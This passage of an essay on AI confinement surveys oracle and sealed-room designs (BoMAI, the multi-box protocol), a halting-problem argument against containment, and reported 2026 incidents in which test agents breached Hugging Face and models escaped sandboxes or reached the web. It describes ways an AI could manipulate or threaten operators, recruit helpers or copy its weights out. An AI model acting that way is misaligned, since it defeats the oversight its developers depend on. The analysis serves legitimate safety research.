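Besides hiding an occasional answer, the design can limit how often the oracle learns. The oracle in the experiment learned only from erased answers. At ten questions a day and a 1% chance of erasure, it would get about 36 lessons a year. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in an imagined world the AI uses for planning, so people get every answer. The builders would need enough control over the AI's planning to make it plan for that world.

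People may want a prediction of what would happen if nobody read it. Someone who asks about future disasters hopes to prevent them, so a forecast of what would happen without the warning is more useful than one that comes true.

Other questions are riskier. An entrant in Armstrong's contest suggested that people promise to write a useful message to their past selves after a week, and ask the oracle to predict it. But if a hostile AI took over during that week in the world where the answer stayed hidden, it could write the message instead. An accurate prediction would then deliver the hostile AI's text to people in the present, even though the oracle had no goal of manipulating them. The danger grows if people use a chain of predictions to relay messages from further in the future. One participant first concluded that nobody should use oracles with long answers, but later accepted that pausing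 their use after each erasure would break such chains.

Another entrant admitted that his own proposal could not guarantee that the trained AI would have the aim its trainers rewarded. If the AI came to want freedom for its own sake, a score of zero would not deter it from persuading its readers. The same doubt applies to any design that relies on rewards to make helpers useless.

### An operator locked in with the AI

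*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an AI, BoMAI, that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI writes text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the computer first ends the episode and gives zero reward for every remaining step. For example, if the operator leaves after four of ten steps, BoMAI loses whatever reward it would have received in the other six. Otherwise, the episode ends at a time limit.

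BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximize its reward in the current episode. Those rewards are final before the operator can do anything outside, so BoMAI has no reason to ask him for help, even though it could. This differs from a low-bandwidth oracle, which would benefit from help but has no way to ask for it. Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI could still affect the world by making the operator "its agent", knowingly or unknowingly, after he leaves.

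The AI might, however, try to get a higher reward by threatening to cause damage outside. Cohen and colleagues reply that it could cause damage only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing when he leaves. That is a good reply if the operator recognizes the threat, but he would also have to discard any useful answer the AI gave him.

BoMAI must also come to believe from experience that outside events cannot affect its reward. It might instead suspect that its true reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds. In that case it could try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that later alters the memory. The operator would then be an unwitting helper, which a sealed door alone doesn't rule out.

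Cohen and colleagues deal with this by penalizing models of the world that use more memory. BoMAI considers many such models and acts on the most probable one. Other things being equal, a model's starting weight is proportional to *β*^*ℓ*, where *β* is a number between 0 and 1 and *ℓ* is the amount of memory the model needs during an episode. If *β* is one half, ten extra cells of memory divide the weight by 1,024. A model that keeps track of the outside world during an episode should need more memory than one that treats that world as frozen until the door opens. A severe enough penalty should therefore make BoMAI favor models in which plans involving the outside world are useless.

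Besides the sealed room, the proof makes three main assumptions: the true description of BoMAI's world is among the models it considers, any sufficiently accurate model in which outside events affect the reward needs more memory than the true one, and nobody has tampered with the computer. Under these assumptions, the chance that BoMAI eventually uses only models that give it no outside ambitions approaches 1 as *β* approaches 0.

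"Eventually" is a serious limitation, because the proof guarantees nothing about the AI's early behavior. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would soon learn that rewards stop when the door opens, well before it knew enough about the outside to make elaborate plans. They offer some indirect evidence for the memory assumption: among the better programs on a public leaderboard for simulated tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. They also say that nobody could run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. They hope it will guide practical designs, much as simple theoretical methods of play preceded strong chess programs.

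The room protects people from an AI that plots against them, but not from its bad advice. The operator can ask for long explanations and discuss them, but he has to give the reward before he can test anything outside. The AI therefore has a reason to be convincing, but a reason to be correct only as far as the operator can tell the difference. Cohen and colleagues suggest that when an answer proves faulty, a better-informed team should go in and ask for the best argument against the next proposal. This could work well for mathematics, but a drug trial takes years and happens outside, so a formula that poisons patients may get the same reward as one that cures them.

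*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) points out that, for simple tasks, an automatic system could replace the operator and give the rewards. But people would still have to take the result out of the room and use it.

### Boxes with no human readers

*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) proposes a design with no human readers. Several very different superintelligences, each in its own box, submit proofs that they are aligned, meaning they have the aims people want. They judge each other's proofs through a shared system that allows no direct messages. An AI earns a reputation by agreeing with the group whose judgments are most consistent, and it can leave once several reputable AIs accept its proof.

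Negozio compares this to a professor whose students blame a flat tire for missing an exam. If she asks each one separately which tire it was, liars will probably give different answers. Isolated superintelligences should likewise find it easier to agree on the truth than on a lie. But students who had all read the same story about a flat tire might give the same false answer, and AIs that learned from the same human texts might share a mistake. Negozio assumes that the AIs are different enough and that somebody has already solved the problem of boxing them.

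Under this scheme, the AIs never communicate with a human, so they can't persuade anyone to do anything. But they also do no work for people, and the scheme's only product is an AI that the system has classified as fit to release. That classification is a single bit, but it has very large consequences because it frees the AI.

### A theorem about harmful programs

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argued that containment fails for a reason unrelated to persuasion. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alfonseca and colleagues used this result as follows:

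1. Suppose there were a checker that could always tell whether running a given program would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* with any input, and write a new program that first runs *T* and then, if *T* stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people exactly when *T* stops.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether *T* stops. Turing proved that no program can do this in every case, so the checker cannot exist.

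To apply this to a superintelligence, they assume that it can run any program on any input and has at least one way to harm people. They count an AI as containable only if a strategy blocks it whenever there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act.

A box can work without a perfect filter, which the theorem rules out. A cautious keeper can refuse everything he cannot show to be safe, which blocks some harmless actions but lets no harmful ones through. Particular programs can also be much easier to judge than programs in general. Yampolskiy (2020) pointed out in *On Controllability of AI* that people can completely verify a program that only plays tic-tac-toe. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that such methods work for restricted kinds of software, including some used to schedule trains, but not for a superintelligence that takes in the state of the world.

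They may be right that nobody could verify the superintelligence itself, but the keepers of a sealed room can check much simpler things, such as whether a cable leaves the room or whether any of 1,024 answers is dangerous. The proof even treats running *T* as harmless because an abstract computer is isolated from the world. All the harm comes from the extra step at the end, and a box is meant to stop the AI from taking such a step.

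The theorem matters more when people want to take software out of the box. No scanner can correctly judge every program an AI might write, so keepers who take programs from it must either accept only kinds they can verify or take a risk. The same is true of software written by people, and Alfonseca and colleagues note that people already run billions of programs with no formal guarantee of safety.

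### How much usefulness to give up

Most academic writers on boxing expect it to give people more time or to help with weaker AIs. Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that oracles may be safer than other kinds of advanced AI. Everitt, Lea and Hutter wrote in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) that a box could be useful for more limited systems even if a highly intelligent one would break out. In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), Yampolskiy responded to Chalmers by proposing a protocol that he hoped would delay harm while people benefited from the AI. In IAI's *The AI containment problem*, he called secure long-term confinement unlikely and hoped to give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution.

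Babcock and colleagues described containment in 2017 as a tool for testing AIs until their builders can make them safe in other ways. They thought that narrow channels could stop even a superintelligence from tricking its operator, and that researchers had done far less to stop it from hacking its way out. They also warned that researchers may disable an essential part of a container if it gets in their way, so past a certain point, making a container less useful also makes it less secure.

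The number of uses matters too. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, calculated that if each use of an oracle has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal error, people have a 90% chance of avoiding one over 1,000 uses and a 37% chance over 10,000. He thought a sufficiently superintelligent oracle would be too dangerous to use even once. For weaker ones, he suggested asking for a program that does a narrow job, such as searching for drugs, so that people need to consult the oracle only once. This reduces the number of questions but allows a much longer answer. At one bit per character, a 10,000-character program carries as much information as 1,000 answers each chosen from a list of 1,024, and no scanner can be sure of judging a program correctly.

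In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring how useful advice from an untrustworthy AI is. Each chess player gets an oracle that may be trying to make them lose, and the chance of this is high enough that always obeying the oracle is worse than always ignoring it. A player might still do better by following only the suggestions they can recognize as good. Miller and colleagues considered oracles only moderately promising and likely to work for a short time at best, but worth studying because the stakes are high.

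How much people have to give up depends mostly on how well they can check an answer without trusting the AI. The loss may be small for a computer-checkable mathematical proof. A program inside the box can check the proof and send out one bit indicating that the theorem is true, though mathematicians wouldn't get the explanation. To find a drug among a million known compounds, people need 20 bits from the box and then have to run their own trials. A new compound is harder, because its formula has to leave the box and somebody has to make it.

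Premise 2 is therefore too strong. A useful box needs somebody to act on its output, but that person need not read free text, and under the right assumptions the AI gains nothing from the help. The short-list design protects best against deliberate accomplices because it doesn't depend on the AI having learned the right aim, provided that nobody asks a long series of linked questions. It also limits the AI's usefulness the most. The corporation that Atkins imagined in 1998 could use it to choose among its own plans, but not to get better ones, which is why it bought a superintelligence.

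## Whether the confined AI is a contrived scenario

All of these designs assume that somebody wants to keep a powerful AI in a box. If nobody does, the confinement argument could be sound but apply only to a situation that never arises.

### The charge of contrivance

Yudkowsky called the isolated machine unrealistic in 1999. Colin Hales went further in July 2002, in a reply to Yudkowsky's announcement of the role-play games. Hales argued that an AI that understood its jailer's beliefs and experience well enough to talk its way out would never have been confined in the first place. He did not explain why, but he may have thought that an AI could learn that much about people only through long contact with them, and that an AI with so much contact is hardly confined.

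Yudkowsky mostly agreed. He expected some people to still argue for using a sealed laboratory as a larger box, or for exposing the AI to the outside world during training and confining it afterwards. Language models have since made the second idea quite practical. They learn about people from stored text, so a model can know a great deal about jailers in general before talking to one. It would still have to learn about the particular person at the terminal.

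Today the scenario is more often called contrived because companies can make more money from an AI they don't confine. Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page of the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They recall that skeptics used to insist nobody would be dumb enough to give an advanced AI much freedom, and they now find the idea that laboratories might box their AIs "rather quaint". An AI that can read a customer's email and search the web is more profitable than one that can't, and Microsoft and Apple were already building such AI into their products. Smaller developers connect each new model to every tool they can find. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a company that held back would lose control of the future to a more reckless one.

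More than a billion people now use AI, and some give it email accounts and payment cards, as Fry did with Cass. One participant in the forum thread *AI box question* doubted that boxing was "a live debate anymore", since people were eager to give models full web access. Another argued that developers could not limit an AI to a few lines of output even if they wanted to, because they have to debug it while they build it.

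Yudkowsky and Soares gave the laboratories too much credit when they wrote that AIs do not get internet access during training, even though the computers they train on are online. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes a training run in May 2026 in which agents could reach the web through a controlled service.

### Isolation in the laboratories since the incidents

The objection that a confined AI is a contrived scenario applies much more to products than to tests. Before releasing a model, a developer has to find out what it can do, in a place where it cannot harm anyone. Some of OpenAI's sandboxes were meant to have no internet access or tools. Others had a browser or a way to install software because the work required it.

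The break-in at Hugging Face made the quality of these sandboxes a public issue. Fortune asked in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) whether the incident would finally lead to regulation. Two days later, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), a spokesperson called it "an unprecedented incident" and promised a technical report. Security experts told Alspach (2026), in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, that developers might have to test the most capable models with no outside connection, a setup close to the box that others had dismissed as quaint.

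OpenAI's report, published in August, set out changes to its security, monitoring, alignment and incident handling. High-risk work would have no direct or indirect internet access, though tasks that needed web content could use a stored copy. Two independent network barriers would surround it, in case one failed. The company also extended its automatic monitoring of models' reasoning and actions. In June, on-call staff had investigated an alert about the agents and advised that the test could continue. Under the new rules, staff who receive a serious alert are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI believes the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

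These measures did not prevent another failure. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, writes that a model in training reached the web on September 20, less than four weeks after the report, because of a misconfigured server. 程 (2026), in *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型*, writes that the model contacted an outside chatbot and that OpenAI then stopped training for 11 days. As in the Irregular tests, people had left a way out by mistake, so the model did not have to persuade anyone.

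OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, announced that the company had moved the training of its most advanced models into an "offline world", where they practice on a stored copy of the web. Kurfürst (2026), citing TechCrunch in *OpenAI odstřihla trénink AI od internetu*, notes that until recently people at AI laboratories had described cutting AI development off from the internet as almost unfeasible. One difficulty was that models have to practice searching for information and using websites if their training is to resemble their later work. A stored copy allows much of that practice without a live connection.

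OpenAI still does not isolate its models completely, and said that doing so is not feasible for now because it needs outside services to run and monitor its experiments. It then told its strongest models to attack the new setup and gave them the setup's source code. The models found weaknesses in almost all of the remaining services, and some got out of their sandboxes. OpenAI said that its monitoring currently catches every such attempt, but that future models may find weaknesses nobody knows about. This gives some support to both sides of the argument, since a leading company did isolate its models, but much of the trouble came from the connections it still needed.

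Other companies have tightened their arrangements too. Kitson reports that Anthropic recently turned off live web access for its internal evaluations. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his essay, in which he gives the main aims as improving "the security guarding its model weights" and the model's alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related work.

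Guarding a model's weights makes it harder for the model to copy itself out and for a person to steal it. A thief who copies the weights and runs them on another machine has helped the AI escape, even if it never communicated with him. The role-play games don't include anyone like this thief.

These delays are far smaller than the thousandfold slowdown that Yudkowsky guessed at in 1998. OpenAI lost 11 days of training and Anthropic at least six weeks. Neither has completely isolated its AI, though, and Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He wants the law to place similar burdens on competitors. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he called for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organizations, and for blocking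 the training or release of models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety.

Bruce Schneier, who writes about computer security, thinks this kind of effort comes too late. In Foreign Policy's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, he argued that pauses, kill switches and limits on who may use a model are futile. Most apply in only one country, while anyone can download capable open models that are at most a few months behind the best American ones. But he did not list the isolation of tests among these measures, and it does not depend on everyone else doing the same. A developer's newest model may have no equal elsewhere for those few months, and isolating it can stop that particular model from attacking anyone. Some of Schneier's readers, including one who wrote "Airgapping is a thing," blamed the company instead.

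### A forecast, or an answer to a proposal

How far developers will isolate their models is a factual question, and the answer changed considerably between May and October 2026. But people who call the scenario contrived often also disagree with its defenders about the scenario's purpose, and news from the laboratories can't settle that disagreement.

People seem unlikely to keep the first superintelligence in a sealed room. Developers have strong reasons to connect their AIs to other systems, and even OpenAI's offline training leaves some connections open. Anyone who plans for a single gatekeeper at a terminal may be preparing for the wrong danger.

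In the original debates, however, the scenario was a response to people who thought a box would keep everyone safe. Atkins, the doubter, supplied the sealed facility and its strict procedures. Yudkowsky told Hales that arguments over larger boxes would be "moot" if one could clearly demonstrate that humans cannot keep the AI in. Someone who argues that a plan would fail does not have to show that anyone will carry it out, and if nobody would build the box, that is another reason not to rely on it.

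In 2025 it was fair to object that the confinement argument mattered little because nobody still proposed confining an AI. Since then, the experts who spoke to Alspach have revived part of that plan, but they want to confine a model during its tests, while the argument is about a superintelligence that people keep using. Confinement that would fail after ten years may be good enough for a two-week test.

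The scenario is also useful for studying persuasion. That use does not depend on whether anyone would build the room, but it does require a gatekeeper who resembles the people who would really have the job. The complaint that the games used the wrong gatekeepers is therefore a more serious objection than the complaint that real AIs are online.

### If the strictest box fails

Defenders can also treat the sealed room as a limiting case. If the strictest box fails, the looser arrangements used in practice must fail too.

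A looser box is at least as easy to escape as a strict one if the AI is the same in both and every way out of the strict box also exists in the looser one. Suppose a superintelligence has a 30% chance of getting out of a sealed room. If someone adds a network link and changes nothing else, its chance is still at least 30%, because it can do whatever would have worked without the link.

In practice, other conditions usually change too. OpenAI's sandboxes have connections, but also monitors that alert staff at any hour. The keepers of a sealed room might trust the walls and stop checking, as the officers at Clinton did with their bed counts. Researchers may also disable a strict container that gets in their way, as Babcock and colleagues warned. A looser arrangement with alert staff may therefore hold when a stricter one fails.

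The inference also works in only one direction. If a model spends a year in a sealed room without getting out, that doesn't show what it would do with an email account. Similarly, a room that can't hold a superintelligence may still hold a weaker AI. The table combines the two kinds of box with the two kinds of AI.

| | Today's models | A superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox with some connections | Some got out in 2026 | Should be able to do the same |
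| Sealed room with a text terminal | Open | Gets out, if the confinement argument is sound |

Much weaker models have already escaped ordinary sandboxes, so showing that a superintelligence could do the same no longer requires the sealed-room scenario. The argument from this limiting case was more useful before such incidents had occurred.

Neither the incidents nor the thought experiment shows whether a really strict box would hold the models the laboratories have now, which is the question that matters most to them. The incidents involved weaker barriers, and the thought experiment involves a stronger AI. To find out, someone will have to build such a box and test it, much as OpenAI tested its own sandboxes. If the box held, the result would apply only to models no more capable than the one tested, so developers would have to repeat the test with each new generation.

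### Alice and the uses of a superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares give another reason for thinking the room is irrelevant. They imagine an AI that is allowed to talk to only one person, Alice, who hopes to produce miraculous new technology with its help. Alice would almost certainly have to do many things she did not fully understand, so she would in effect serve as the AI's arms and legs.

They argue that builders can keep an AI from affecting the world by burying its computers in a dozen meters of concrete, which makes it safe but useless. Letting it affect the world so that it can be used gives up that safety. They write that people often misread this argument as the narrower claim that a clever enough AI could manipulate even the most paranoid gatekeeper, though they think it probably could.

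This argument is much harder to dismiss as contrived, because Alice doesn't have to work in a sealed room. An engineer who builds what a fully connected AI has designed is in the same position as Alice. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on premise 2 of the confinement argument, that people act on what the AI writes, and need premise 3 only in its weakest sense, where the helper doesn't know she is helping.

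But they go too quickly from saying that some uses are dangerous to saying that any use gives up the safety. People have options between not using the AI at all and trusting it fully. They could limit it to answers they can check, such as a computer-checked proof or a choice from a short list. The person who started *AI box question* believed that a superintelligence could do anything to a human through a text terminal, but still could not see how an AI limited to "Yes", "No" or "Maybe" would be a risk.

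One reply granted that this might work in theory, but did not see how anyone could save the world with so little access. That is also the best response Yudkowsky and Soares could give. People want a superintelligence for inventions beyond human ability, and checking such an invention would be like trying to understand a machine built by aliens with a strong incentive to trick us. The comparison seems right for microscopic robots but wrong for a theorem. The two sides disagree about a factual question, how much of a superintelligence's value lies in answers that people can check, and neither has evidence about a real superintelligence.

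### Whether to make the AI trustworthy instead

People have long used the scenario to argue for building AI that does not need to be confined. Bostrom expressed the same hope in 1998 when he remarked that no police are needed if nobody wants to commit crimes. Yudkowsky and Soares think that, in principle, alignment could work but getting good results from a confined, unaligned AI could not.

The failure of boxes does not by itself support this conclusion, because it is not evidence that anyone can make an AI trustworthy. If neither approach works, people should not build the AI. Amodei accepts a version of this. He believes people can build AI safely, but he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

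Suppose *a* is the chance that an AI tries to get out and *b* is the chance that the barrier fails if it tries. The chance of a deliberate escape is *a* × *b*. If *a* and *b* are both 10%, that chance is 1%, and halving either one halves it. If the confinement argument is right about a superintelligence, *b* is close to 1 however good the box is, and the builders can reduce the risk only by reducing *a*. So the conclusion follows for a superintelligence, provided that someone will build and use it. With weaker systems, better confinement and a more trustworthy AI both reduce the risk.

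OpenAI has some evidence that *a* can be greatly reduced with little effort. The models that broke into Hugging Face were running with only light, generic instructions. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI added the instructions and software from its coding product, which encourage a model to stay within bounds. This could cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test to less than 1% of its earlier level. That is encouraging, but laboratories run a great many tests. If a tenth of 100,000 runs would otherwise have included such an attack, a cut to 1% would still leave 100 runs with one. The result is also weak evidence about an AI that was hiding its aims and would follow the instructions only while it expected a check.

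Making an AI trustworthy also takes time. OpenAI points out that the models in its research sandboxes may not have completed their safety and alignment training, so the company cannot yet rely on the results. It also needs somewhere safe to test whether the training worked. Hanson's proposal on the Extropians list likewise put containment before release. People would probably need something like a jail to produce a trustworthy AI and to find out whether they had succeeded, even if the finished AI might not need one.

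Neither company has chosen between the two. OpenAI plans more training in safe behavior alongside its new barriers, and Anthropic gave both security and alignment as reasons for its delay. OpenAI loosens the confinement as a model nears public release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes sandboxes during research, close monitoring when staff use a model, and safeguards against misuse and misalignment once customers have it. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the Hugging Face incident showed that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

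### Helpers for an AI that is already in use

If the most widely used AIs are not in boxes, human help might matter more outside a box than inside it. A boxed AI would talk to perhaps twenty people, while a system with a billion users would have 1,000 willing accomplices even if only one user in a million would knowingly help it. It would presumably have many more unwitting helpers. Yudkowsky and Soares expect there to be far too many conversations for people to monitor effectively. The AI would not have to identify the helpful users in advance, since it could respond to whoever offered.

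An AI with an internet connection can do much more for itself than a sealed one. It can send messages, write and run programs and, if someone has given it a payment card, buy things. The models that left their sandboxes in 2026 did so without recruiting anyone. A sealed AI needs a person for every act beyond the screen, so it can hardly escape without human help, and it has few people to ask. An internet connection makes help much easier to find, but also often unnecessary.

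A connected AI still needs people for physical work, though it can hire them, and for anything that requires a legal identity. It may also need their help to escape by copying itself. The users of a commercial chatbot cannot reach its weights, as GPT-4o's defenders discovered, so even a thousand willing accomplices among them would be little help. Comparatively few employees have access, and the company chooses them. To copy itself out, a chatbot with a billion users would therefore need a flaw in the company's security, a thief or one of those employees, much like the AI in the sealed room. This obstacle to copying does not apply to the open models that worry Schneier, because anyone may download and run them.

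An AI in wide use has less need to escape if it wants influence. Its users already put its code into their programs and act on its advice, and most would not think of this as helping it. The company that runs it can still switch it off, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but more people will object as more come to depend on it.
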